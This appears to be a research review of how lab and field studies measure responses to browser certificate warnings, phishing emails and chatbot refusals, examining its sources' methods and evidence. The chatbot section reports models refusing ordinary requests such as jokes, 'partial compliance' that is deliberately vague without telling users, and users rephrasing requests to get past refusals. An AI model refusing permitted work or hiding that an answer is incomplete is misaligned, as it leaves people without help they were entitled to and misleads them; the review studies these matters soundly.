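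Telemetry contains some clues about what people were thinking. Chrome's warning explained what was wrong with the certificate, and people clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. This difference suggests that some people read and understood the warnings, unless the two errors tended to occur on different kinds of site. The untrusted-issuer warning was the most common, and people clicked through it fastest. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. People may also have clicked quickly because they had met these particular faults before and knew they were harmless.

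### Changing the warning for real users

To separate the effect of the design from differences between the two browsers' users, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome’s SSL Warning*, randomly gave some Chrome users one of six new certificate warnings, with a seventh group keeping the old one. They recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days in August 2013. (SSL is the older name for the technology that secures the connection.)

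| Warning shown in Chrome | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Chrome's usual warning | 67.9% |
| With a picture of a policeman | 68.9% |
| With a picture of a criminal | 66.5% |
| With a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 56.1% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning, no picture | 55.9% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning in Google's style | 55.8% |

Firefox's design worked better, but it lowered the click-through rate by 12 points, compared with a 37-point gap between the browsers. The real Firefox warning also had a final pop-up box, where 15% of people turned back. Felt and colleagues estimated that including this box would have lowered the rate by another 8 points, so design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap.

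The pictures tested an idea from psychology experiments, in which people behaved more cooperatively near images of watching eyes. In Chrome, the picture of a staring policeman made no useful difference. In Firefox, 98% of people who clicked the first button went on to click the next, so the extra click deterred few of them. That figure leaves out anyone who never clicked the first button, so hiding the way through may still deter some people.

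The 12-point difference may overstate the benefit. Each computer was equally likely to be assigned to any group, yet the three groups with Firefox's design saw about 10% more warnings on average than the four with Chrome's. A plausible reason is that some people who turned back tried the site again and saw the warning again, which added to the number of heeded warnings. The average click-through rate was about 18% lower with Firefox's design, but the number of click-throughs was only about 9% lower.

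Much of the remaining gap between the browsers probably came from how long they remembered a decision to click through a warning. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, tested this in Chrome by varying only the time before the same warning could reappear on a site where someone had clicked through. In a sample of 1.6 million warnings, adherence (the share of warnings that people did not click through) was 56% when Chrome forgot the decision at the next restart, 70% when it remembered for a week and 75% when it remembered for three months.

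This 19-point difference is larger than the effect of any design in the 2013 experiment, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people became more careful. Someone whose office uses a badly configured website might click through the same warning every morning. If Chrome stores her decision for three months, she clicks through it about four times a year but visits the site just as often. Weinberger and Felt hoped that sparing people such warnings would lead them to take the rest more seriously, but adherence rates alone can't show whether that happened.

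Keeping a person's decision to click through for longer also leaves them exposed for longer if they made it during a real attack. The researchers tried to measure this with a "regret rate", the share of cases in which people who had clicked through a warning turned back when they next saw it. The rate was 16% when Chrome kept the decision only until restart, 21% when it kept it for a week, and 26% when it kept it for three months. The researchers chose a week as a compromise, and Chrome adopted it in 2015.

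The result suggests that browser rankings can depend on how long each browser remembers users' decisions. Firefox users heeded about two-thirds of certificate warnings in 2013. With the same warning on the screen, Chrome's rate would be lower than Firefox's if it forgot decisions at restart and higher if it kept them for a week. Weinberger and Felt also warned against comparing field rates directly with laboratory rates. In a laboratory, everyone sees a fixed number of warnings in a short time, while at home the number is unknown and depends partly on earlier decisions. In Firefox, people who turned back could see the same warning again, but people who clicked through usually could not. This lowers the measured click-through rate, so part of the gap between 33% in real use and 55–80% in the laboratory may come from counting repeated warnings.

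### Heeding a warning without understanding it

Google's researchers also tried to write a warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced Chrome's technical explanation with a short message that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details. They also made the button for going back bright blue and put the link for continuing in plain gray text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced".

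They tested the new text, with and without the new layout, on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new text and the new layout. Adding the new layout therefore produced nearly all of the improvement, but the team did not test it with the old text. Because the new text had little effect, Firefox's change of wording is less likely to explain the gap between the laboratory studies and the telemetry, although the two browsers changed their text in different ways.

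After Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. The pre-release users in the experiment had heeded fewer warnings than the general public, by about 6 points for the old warning, but their adherence improved by a similar amount, 27 points compared with 25. Laboratory volunteers may differ from the public in more ways than users of pre-release browsers do, and Felt and colleagues had tested both pre-release users and the public during their ordinary browsing.

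The new text hardly improved understanding. The team collected 7,537 answers to short surveys that people completed to get past a website's paywall. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email, which is the correct answer, or give the computer malware. With the new text, 49% answered correctly, compared with 38% for Chrome's old text, but random guessing would give 50%. Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% of people who read the new text chose bank statements. Most thought that everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

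Participants in this survey faced no danger and just wanted to read an article, so they may have given the warning less thought than they would in real life. Felt and colleagues argued that this mattered little, because Chrome users made half of their decisions at real certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds. On that evidence, adherence is a poor measure of understanding, since the layout steered many people into going back.

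Some users who seemed to heed Chrome's warning may not have been persuaded by it. If a user doesn't find the hidden link, gives up on Chrome and opens the page in another browser, Chrome counts the warning as heeded. Felt and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, so they watched Google's help pages for complaints. Researchers can observe such behavior more easily in a laboratory. Some participants in Sunshine's study asked to switch browsers because Firefox's warning was too complicated to get past, which suggests that the warning's low click-through rate was partly due to confusion.

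### Asking people at the moment of a warning

In 2013, Akhawe and Felt suggested a way to find out why people click through real warnings. Researchers could install an extension in volunteers' browsers that asks a few questions when a real warning appears. This is a form of experience sampling, in which people answer short surveys during their normal day. Volunteers might become more cautious once they realized the study was about warnings, so Akhawe and Felt proposed hiding its focus by also asking about other parts of the browser.

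In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when they encountered a real warning. Users gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring it, which varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant problem in modern warnings, such as habituation, that stopped people from deciding well. They concluded that better warnings would have to clear up a range of smaller misunderstandings.

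These survey answers count against warning fatigue as the main explanation for the fast clicks in Chrome's telemetry, though they don't rule it out. People who dismiss a warning from habit may not realize it, and will still give a reason if asked. A user's belief that a site was safe also doesn't establish that it was. But respondents were describing a decision they had just made about a page they had chosen to open, which is better evidence than what they say they would do in a hypothetical case.

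If people's reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning depend on the situation, a laboratory study that shows everyone the warning on the same two websites can capture only a few of those reasons. Adding participants would make the study's percentages more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. Brunswik advised researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Here, that would mean testing the warning on familiar and unfamiliar sites, and during tasks participants could easily drop as well as tasks they have to finish.

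## Phishing tests when people know to look

A phishing email is made to look like it comes from someone the reader trusts, so that she will click on a link, open a file or type in a password. Researchers test how people deal with such emails in three main ways. They may tell volunteers that some emails in a set are fraudulent and ask which. They may give volunteers the emails without that warning, usually as the inbox of a fictional office worker, and record what the volunteers do with each one. Or they may work with an employer that sends harmless imitations to its staff on an ordinary working day and counts who clicks.

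*F for Fake*, by Blythe, Petrie and Clark, reports an online survey in which 224 people detected about 80% of phishing emails. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, reviewed 48 papers on tests in normal use and found that 21% of recipients fell for the email on average. The other 79% didn't necessarily recognize it as phishing, so this result can't be compared directly with the survey's 80%. Before one of these tests, the researchers sent a genuine informational email, and only four in ten recipients clicked its link. The rest presumably didn't read it or didn't care, and many of them would have ignored a fake for the same reason.

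Click rates at work show how often a phishing attack succeeds, but not how well people can tell a fake email from a real one. They also reveal little about why one person clicks and another doesn't, which Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues say is why researchers turned to role-play experiments. These experiments can measure the ability to spot a fake, but only in people who have agreed to go through someone else's email.

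### What the announcement changes

In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 participants to manage 50 emails in a role-play, some of them phishing emails, and told only half the participants that the study was about identifying phishing. The informed participants handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

A reader can catch more phishing emails by becoming suspicious of everything, which also makes her flag more genuine emails (false alarms), or by getting better at telling the two kinds apart. According to *Phishing for the Truth*, the informed participants got better at telling them apart and were not just more willing to call an email phishing. They seem to have looked more carefully, which fits the extra time they took.

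The results of such studies are hard to correct when the announcement leads people to examine each email more closely than they would at work, because the study then measures an ability that they may seldom use. If the announcement only made people more suspicious, researchers could use the false alarms to estimate how many phishing emails the same people would catch when less suspicious. *The design of phishing studies*, a later report on the experiment, treats this closer examination as a limit on how far phishing studies generalize.

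Announcing a phishing test could also hide the benefit of a design that works mainly by reminding people to be careful, such as a banner that marks emails from outside the company.

Priming had no detectable protective effect in the bank and password studies, so its effect probably depends on the task. Extra attention helps more when people check 50 emails in a row than when they log in once. Even the uninformed half of Parsons's participants knew they were in a study and had nothing of their own to lose, so their results don't represent normal behavior either. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?*, a related role-play experiment by Pattinson, Jerram and other members of the same team, says that it does not claim to measure actual susceptibility.

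Results of phishing tests depend on what participants are asked to do, as well as on whether they are told to expect phishing. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) found that people perform differently when they judge whether a message is phishing than when they decide what to do with it. At work, people mostly have to decide what to do with a message.

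### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to raise the alarm. Suppose each email gives the reader a level of suspicion that can be written as a score. Genuine emails score 0 on average and phishing emails score higher, but scores for both vary, forming two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the reader can't tell the emails apart. The threshold is the score above which she treats an email as phishing. With a lower threshold, she catches more phishing emails but also flags more genuine ones.

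The best threshold depends on how common phishing is. With a d′ of 2, a phishing email is e^(2*t* − 2) times as likely as a genuine one to score *t*. To make as few mistakes as possible, a reader should set her threshold where this ratio equals the number of genuine emails per phishing email. If half of the emails are phishing, that number is 1 and the best threshold is 1, halfway between the two averages. She then catches 84% of the phishing emails and flags 16% of the genuine ones.

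If only 1% of the emails are phishing, the best threshold rises to about 3.3. The same reader, with the same ability, now does best by catching about 10% of the phishing emails and flagging 0.05% of the genuine ones, even though such a low catch rate looks like negligence. The table shows what would happen if she kept her old threshold, with each row assuming 10,000 emails and a d′ of 2.

| Share of phishing | Threshold | Phishing emails caught | Genuine emails flagged |
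|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 (best) | 4,207 of 5,000 | 793 of 5,000 |
| 1% | 1.0 (unchanged) | 84 of 100 | 1,571 of 9,900 |
| 1% | 3.3 (best if both errors cost the same) | 10 of 100 | 5 of 9,900 |
| 1% | 2.1 (best if a miss costs ten times as much) | 44 of 100 | 158 of 9,900 |

With the old threshold she would catch 74 more phishing emails, but she would also treat more than 1,500 genuine messages as fraudulent. The figure of 10% assumes that both errors are equally harmful, which is rarely true. A missed phishing email can let an attacker into a company's network, while a false alarm may only delay a reply. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1 again, even when only 1% of emails are phishing.

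A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate and the prevalence (the share of emails that are phishing). A training course that raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% may have taught people to recognize phishing or just made them more suspicious of all email.

### When attacks are rare

In many laboratory studies, half of the emails are phishing. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) used this proportion in *Better Beware*, while noting that less than 1% of actual emails are phishing. A realistic proportion would have been impractical, because each participant judged 19 phishing emails and would have had to read 1,900 emails to see that many at a prevalence of 1%. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, another laboratory study with equal numbers of real and fake emails, mentions the same difficulty. Its participants also knew the aim of the research and had unlimited time,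 both of which probably made them more accurate.

The calculation above describes an ideal reader who knows how common phishing is. Real people may not know, and they may not adjust even if they do. To find out, researchers have to vary the prevalence and see how people respond.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) varied how common email attacks were in a simulated clerical job. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a better spam filter makes the remaining attacks rarer, and users are then more likely to miss them. The number of successful attacks can still fall if the filter stops enough of them.

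The experiment had only 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky. Each person in the 1% prevalence group saw only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result for rare attacks comes from about 33 emails, too few to estimate how often people would miss such attacks at work.

Much more evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase or a tumor in a scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between targets that appeared about half the time and targets that appeared 1–30% of the time. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Raising the threshold is the right direction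 according to the theory, but this doesn't show that people raise it by the best amount.

Part of this shift may come from the laboratory setting. It was significantly larger in experiments that told participants after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback follows items with no target, so people learn to expect none. Office workers rarely get such feedback about email, and someone who falls for a good fake may never find out. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people begin to count more things as targets when targets become rare. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts than big ones, possibly because weak results went unpublished. People probably miss a larger share of phishing emails when those emails are rare, but neither the ideal reader's 10% nor the visual search results can be used to estimate how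 much larger.

The rewards and penalties in an experiment can also move the threshold. *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web* (Kelley and Bertenthal, 2015) reports that crowdworkers who judged log-in pages at speed had a d′ of only about 0.4 and a strong bias toward logging in, although half of the pages were unsafe. But the penalty for leaving a safe site was twice the penalty for logging in to an unsafe one, so logging in nearly every time was the best strategy for someone with so little ability to tell the pages apart. The crowdworkers' bias may therefore reflect the penalties more than their habits at home.

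### Laboratory scores and people's own computers

If a phishing test measures a real skill, people who do well on it should have fewer security problems outside the laboratory. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) checked this in *Replication* with 98 participants from the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running study that monitored people's home computers with their consent. They gave the participants a phishing test and compared their scores with the records from their computers.

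The participants read a short cartoon about phishing and then went through the email of "Kelly Harmon", a fictional employee. For each message, they said whether it was phishing and what they would do with it. On average they correctly identified 59% of the phishing emails and 74% of the genuine ones. This gives a d′ of roughly 0.9, much lower than the d′ of 2 for the reader in the example above. If 1% of emails were phishing and both errors were equally bad, a person with a d′ of 0.9 would do best to flag almost nothing.

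The scores were similar to those of an earlier group of crowdworkers, and people with better scores also reported more careful security habits, so the test would have seemed to work to a researcher who checked it only against questionnaires. But the scores were unrelated to whether participants' computers held malicious software or files, or had connected to malicious web addresses.

The test may still measure something useful. The monitoring software found malicious files on 84 of 93 computers, which left only nine clean ones for comparison. Because of technical bugs, the researchers did not trust the counts of malicious files and recorded only whether a computer had any. The records were also an indirect measure of phishing at best. Malicious files can arrive with a free game as easily as with an email, so someone excellent at spotting phishing could still download one. People who had installed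 more software were more likely to have malicious files.

*Better Beware* also reports that, in the same data, people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were somewhat less likely to have malicious files (a correlation of −0.27). The result depends heavily on the nine clean computers, and the researchers found no such link with malicious web addresses. A larger study is needed before this result could justify testing employees' confidence.

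Sommestad and Karlzén cite a more direct comparison, in which researchers sent people a fake phishing email and also asked them how they would respond to written scenarios. The two results did not correlate significantly. One email per person is a crude measure, since whether someone clicks depends partly on what they are doing when it arrives, but the finding does not support the idea that scenario tests identify the people who will click.

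### Training at work

Employers that send simulated phishing emails usually show a training page to anyone who clicks. Early laboratory studies found that this training works. The largest randomized workplace trial covered here ran at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on 19,789 employees who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023.

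The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups saw a training page when they clicked on a test email, and the control group saw an error message. Two of the training pages were plain text and two had questions to answer, and one of each pair discussed the email the employee had clicked on. Training probably reduced clicking slightly. Averaged over the ten emails in the study, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjusting for the choice of email and other factors, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training (95% interval 5% to 14%).

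The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see the click rate fall by 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything. Some earlier workplace studies without a control group reported falling click rates, and Ho and colleagues suggest that easier emails may explain part of the decline.

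They also found that more than half of the visits to the training pages ended within 10 seconds, and that employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Volunteers in one of the laboratory studies spent 15 minutes on training. The laboratory results may be correct that people learn from such material when they read it, but they predicted the benefit at work poorly because most employees closed the page.

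People who finished a training page with questions later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who received one but didn't finish it. They may have learned something or been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues favor the first explanation because people who finished pages without questions showed no such benefit. That evidence is at most suggestive, since answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the bottom of a page and so may select more careful people.

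Other randomized workplace studies also found little benefit from training. In a study of 14,000 employees over 15 months by Lain and colleagues, described by Ho and colleagues, trained people clicked more often than the control group. In a later study, Lain's team found that training helped slightly, but emails warning of consequences for future failures worked just as well. This suggests that the useful part of training is the reminder that phishing exists. Participants in laboratory phishing studies often get that reminder before they see the first email.

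### How realistic a fake is at work

A simulated phishing attack reaches people in their own inboxes during their usual work, so it avoids most of the problems of role play, though it still differs from a real attack.

UC San Diego Health had to configure its email system to let the simulated phishing emails past the spam filter, an exemption that real ones don't get. In each of two months, a mistake in the settings for one group led the system to quarantine nearly all of that group's simulated emails. The click rates therefore measure how often employees click on phishing emails that reach them, and real emails like these might seldom have reached them. A skilled attacker may write an email that gets past the filter, but it could be more or less convincing than the simulation.

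The choice of emails raises a similar problem. The hospital took its emails from a security company's template library. The average click rate over ten templates is a fair estimate of the danger only if real attackers use a similar mix. Click rates ranged from 2% to 31%, so a different mix could easily halve or double the average. The number of tests also matters, because 56% of the employees clicked at least once in eight months and a single test would have missed most of them.

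Employees also knew that their employer ran simulations, though not when, and the hospital had assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. This could make them more alert than people who never receive tests, or careless if they learn that clicking has no bad consequences.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found some evidence of carelessness in records of 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Of those who clicked on one fake email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or their knowledge of computers. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger among people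 who engaged with the page than among those who dismissed it, and the researchers suggest that harmless failures may embolden people.

The university did not assign anyone at random, so this explanation depends on how well the statistical model accounts for differences between employees. The hospital experiment is better evidence on the average effect of the training page, which slightly reduced clicking there. The experiment can't rule out that some people became bolder, because Ho and colleagues also found that employees who completed several plain-text sessions were more likely to click later. In both studies, frequent clickers had more chances to see the training, which makes the link between training and later clicking hard to interpret.

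A click is also only the first step of many attacks. In Hydari's data, 12.5% of emails led to a click, but in the campaigns that asked for log-in details, only 3.0% of emails led someone to submit them. A company that reports its click rate as the share of staff who would hand over their passwords may be overstating that share several times over.

Simulated phishing tests can be checked against real attacks. Mimecast, which sells email security, states in its report *Exposing Human Risk* that users are less likely to fall for real phishing than for simulations. However, the report counts the share of users who clicked at least once, which depends on how many emails of each kind they received. If filters stop most real attacks but let every simulation through, more people will click on a simulation even if they are equally careful with both. A fair comparison would count clicks per delivered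 email and use real and simulated messages that are equally convincing.

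## Chatbot refusals in rating studies and in real use

An employer that sends fake phishing emails wants people not to click, but it is harder to say what people should do after a chatbot refuses a request. Developers hope that a refusal will withhold dangerous help without driving away people who had a good reason to ask. They also hope it will lead someone who is ill or in distress to a doctor or a crisis line.

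Each of these aims needs its own measure. A refusal prevented harm if the person dropped the plan, but not if he got the same help from another chatbot. It failed a legitimate user if she never finished her task or stopped using the product. A referral worked if the person contacted someone. The same response can succeed by one measure and fail by another. For example, if the man who wants to get into his girlfriend's phone drops the plan and cancels his subscription, the refusal prevented harm but lost the company a customer.

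Most studies instead ask people how they feel about a refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a literature centered on user studies, in which people generally prefer refusals that give a reason and an alternative.

### Rating replies with an assigned motive

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 American crowdworkers rate eight chatbot replies each, 3,840 in all. The questions touched on offensive language, dangerous topics, privacy and false information. Participants picked topics from a list but didn't write the questions. Each question came with a sentence giving them a motive for asking it, which was harmless half the time and malicious the other half. For a question about how to make a fire without matches, the harmless motive was a camping trip, and the malicious one was that they might need to burn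 the evidence after a crime in a remote area.

An AI model had written the replies in advance, in five styles. For the question about fire, they might look like this:

- A direct refusal says only that the chatbot can't answer.
- An explained refusal adds a reason, such as the risk of starting a wildfire.
- A redirection declines but offers something related, such as advice on campfire safety.
- Partial compliance says that fire needs heat, fuel and air and that people once made it by friction, without explaining how.
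- Full compliance gives usable instructions.

Each participant saw four full answers and one reply in each of the other styles. They rated each reply immediately on ten seven-point scales, including helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again.

Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and direct refusals least. Partial compliance came second, lowering positive ratings by less than half as much as direct refusals did. Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as a refusal because it is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", although users aren't told that anything is missing. They also found that nine language models seldom used it, and that the reward models developers use to score replies during training often ranked it last. Following their advice would therefore mean changing how developers train chatbots.

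The motive had a negligible effect on the ratings. They depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that developers should focus on writing better refusals rather than on detecting intent.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, partly for a statistical reason. Participants themselves seem to have rated whether a reply matched their expectations, moments before or after giving their other ratings. If people with a malicious motive mind a refusal less because they expected it, then their motive has changed their reaction. But in an analysis that also includes the expectation rating, that change will appear to be an effect of expectations.

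In a further analysis, people seemed to react worse to refusals when their motive was malicious than when it was harmless, which is odd because people with a harmless motive have more reason to feel wronged. But the analysis also included a term for whether the chatbot had treated the motive correctly, by refusing a malicious request or answering a harmless one. The motive and the reply together determine whether the treatment was correct, so the data can't separate the effect of correct treatment from a difference in how the two groups react to refusals.

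### An imaginary need for the answer

The assigned motive is a form of role play. Role players in the bank study had nothing of their own to lose by logging in to a suspicious site, and participants in this study had nothing to gain from the answer. A participant who plays a criminal has no evidence to burn, so she loses nothing if the chatbot refuses. She has no reason to rephrase the question or try a search engine, and the study gave her no way to do either. She also changed roles eight times in a session that averaged 15 minutes.

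If the participants playing the camper and the criminal don't want to know how to make a fire, their ratings will mostly reflect whether the reply was polite and on topic. This design would probably have produced the finding that motive hardly matters whether or not it is true of real users. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their roles.

Role play may also have raised the ratings for partial compliance. One of the harmless motives was a science teacher's search for safe experiments with household chemicals. A crowdworker playing the teacher can give a good score to a pleasant paragraph of generalities about chemistry. A real teacher would find it useless when she tried to plan the lesson, and she might then prefer a chatbot that had refused at once. The study can't detect this change in preference, because participants rated the reply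 before they could have used it.

Researchers still have good reasons to use this design. They can't easily recruit people who are planning crimes, and they shouldn't give those people full answers if they do.

### Votes from people who wrote their own requests

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, people type a request, read replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. He used a trained classifier to separate ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morals, from technical refusals, which cite something the model can't do, such as looking up today's gold price.

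| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Voters chose an ethical refusal over an ordinary answer only 4% of the time. They had written the requests themselves, so they did not have to imagine needing an answer. Participants in the rating studies also preferred answers to refusals.

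Pasch also found that ethical refusals won 11% of votes when an automated filter had flagged the request as potentially harmful and 7% when it had not. Pasch suggests that people accept a refusal more readily when the request was clearly inappropriate. Another possible explanation is that the other model is also more likely to refuse a flagged request, and a voter may pick one of two refusals without being happy with either. The higher rate of ties among flagged requests (45% compared with 38%) would fit this explanation, since voters have little reason to prefer one refusal to another. Of the ethical refusals, 70% were replies to requests that the filter had not flagged, including some for jokes or for help with cheating in a video game.

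The votes still differ from real use. When one model refuses and the other answers, the voter sees both responses, so the 4% reflects a comparison that a person who receives only a refusal can't make. Pasch also left out conversations with more than one request, about 14% of the total, to keep the votes easy to interpret, which removed the people who responded to a refusal by trying again. Many Arena users are there to test models and can mark a refusal as a failure without having wanted the answer.

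### What people do next

Public collections of chat logs show what users did after a refusal, but not why. People who ask risky questions tend to leave sooner whether or not the model answers, so a simple comparison of refused and answered requests would overstate the effect of refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem by comparing conversations in which the same model, partly by chance, refused a request in one and answered a nearly identical request in another. The study measured whether the user sent another message, adjusting for the content of the request and how risky it was.

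The adjustment made a large difference for some models. With Koala-13b, an early open model, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but only 3 points less likely once Kireyev had accounted for what they were asking. The method assumes that nothing else about the request, such as a subtle difference in tone, affected both the refusal and the user's decision to continue.

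The logs covered 15 models and yielded 13 reasonably precise estimates, some of them for the same model with different groups of users. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of people who continued by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 17 points, and shrank to 13 and then 10 points in two later versions. For one version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 points in a sample containing only risky requests. The size of the drop depended on who was asking, even with the same model and website, so a company can't assume that a published figure applies to its own chatbot.

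Users sent another message in the same conversation after only 3,046 (14%) of the roughly 22,000 refused requests behind the main estimates. In 58% of the follow-ups that contained text, the user repeated or rephrased the request, and in another 20% the user tried harder to get past the refusal. When the chatbot had answered the request, only 6.5% of follow-ups were of this second kind.

In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5, people seemed 8 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, although the 95% interval ran from −6 to 22 points. Kireyev traced the increase to persistent users who were mostly pursuing the same request. A company that counted every further message as a sign of satisfaction would therefore misread its data.

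The 86% who stopped are even harder to interpret. Some may have dropped a bad idea, while others may have opened a new conversation or gone to a competitor, and all of them appear in the logs as having left. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, provide indirect evidence that some would go elsewhere. They used Arena votes to predict which chatbot people would choose, and found that strict refusals by the leading commercial models let weaker open models compete for risky requests. The study did not observe anyone switching.

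Kireyev's logs also leave out most ordinary customers. They come from two free research services that attracted enthusiasts and testers, cover only conversations that began in English, and involve models from 2023 to 2025. People who pay for a chatbot and have months of conversations stored in it may be slower to leave after a refusal, and people who installed a companion app for comfort may be much more upset by one.

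### Refusals during a crisis

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had received a refusal while seeking support for themselves, and some described what happened afterwards.

One man said that when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him, he felt he "was losing a friend". He was angry and sad, but later decided that it "did the right thing" by telling him to seek help. If he had rated the refusal right away, as Zheng's participants did, he would presumably have given it a very low score. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, whereas a woman with a disability saw the crisis line as a risk because a call might bring the police to her door. The same referral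 can thus help some people and not others for reasons unrelated to its wording.

The woman also preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones. She thought a soft change of subject might feel kinder to new users, but over time it became "camouflage" that made it hard to tell when the chatbot had stopped engaging with her. This is one person's view, and the replies she had in mind were not identical to Zheng's partial compliance. But it is a plausible reason why the style that did best in a 15-minute study might do worse with people who use a chatbot every day.

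Another user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal and found Gemini somewhat more helpful. Without knowing what Gemini told her, we cannot tell whether the refusal protected her, delayed her or led her to a worse source.

Tang and colleagues can show that such reactions occur, but not how common they are. Their participants were American volunteers with an interest in the subject, and the users had to recall their feelings. The survey missed people who were too unwell to take part and those who took a chatbot's advice, found a therapist and thought no more about it. Both groups also rated written accounts of refusals as slightly harmful in the short term (3.49 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral) and about neutral in the long term (4.07). Those accounts came from news reports and online forums, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so the averages are weak evidence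 about the typical refusal.

Researchers have gathered far more data on what chatbots do in such conversations than on what happens to the people. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026) examined 2,550 conversations in which a user turned down a chatbot's suggestion to seek outside help and later changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through nearly all of the user's ten refusals, but after the subject changed, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as persistent and asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change. Across all the chatbots, persistence in recommending help was unrelated to how often they asked about safety after the subject changed. A ranking of chatbots would therefore depend on which behavior researchers counted, and neither count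 measures whether a person would have called anyone.

### What ratings can settle

Ratings are most useful for choosing the wording and tone of a refusal once the developer has decided to refuse. The different kinds of evidence roughly agree on this question. Zheng's participants preferred refusals with a reason to refusals without one, and longer ethical refusals won more votes in Pasch's data. In Kireyev's logs for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the share of people who continued by 17 points and long ones by 10. But in the GPT-3.5 conversations with many persistent users, people were more likely to continue after short refusals.

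Which refusal wording people prefer may depend on how often they see refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 participants a series of 18 replies to general-knowledge questions. The replies included true answers, false answers and, for most groups, statements that the system was unable to answer. Adding a reason to these statements made people more satisfied when they were rare but not when they were frequent. The statements were admissions of ignorance rather than safety refusals, and the researchers chose the questions, but giving reasons could plausibly also fail to raise satisfaction with a chatbot that refuses often.

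The experiment also shows why satisfaction is a bad guide to whether a chatbot should refuse. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. In Zheng's study, people preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with harmful plans. Training a chatbot to maximize such ratings would teach it to refuse less, regardless of the consequences.

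Partial compliance affects both the wording and the substance of a reply, so its high ratings are not enough to show that developers should use it. Developers would also need to know whether the vague reply withholds what a dangerous person needs, and whether an honest user realizes that something is missing. Zheng's survey didn't cover either question.

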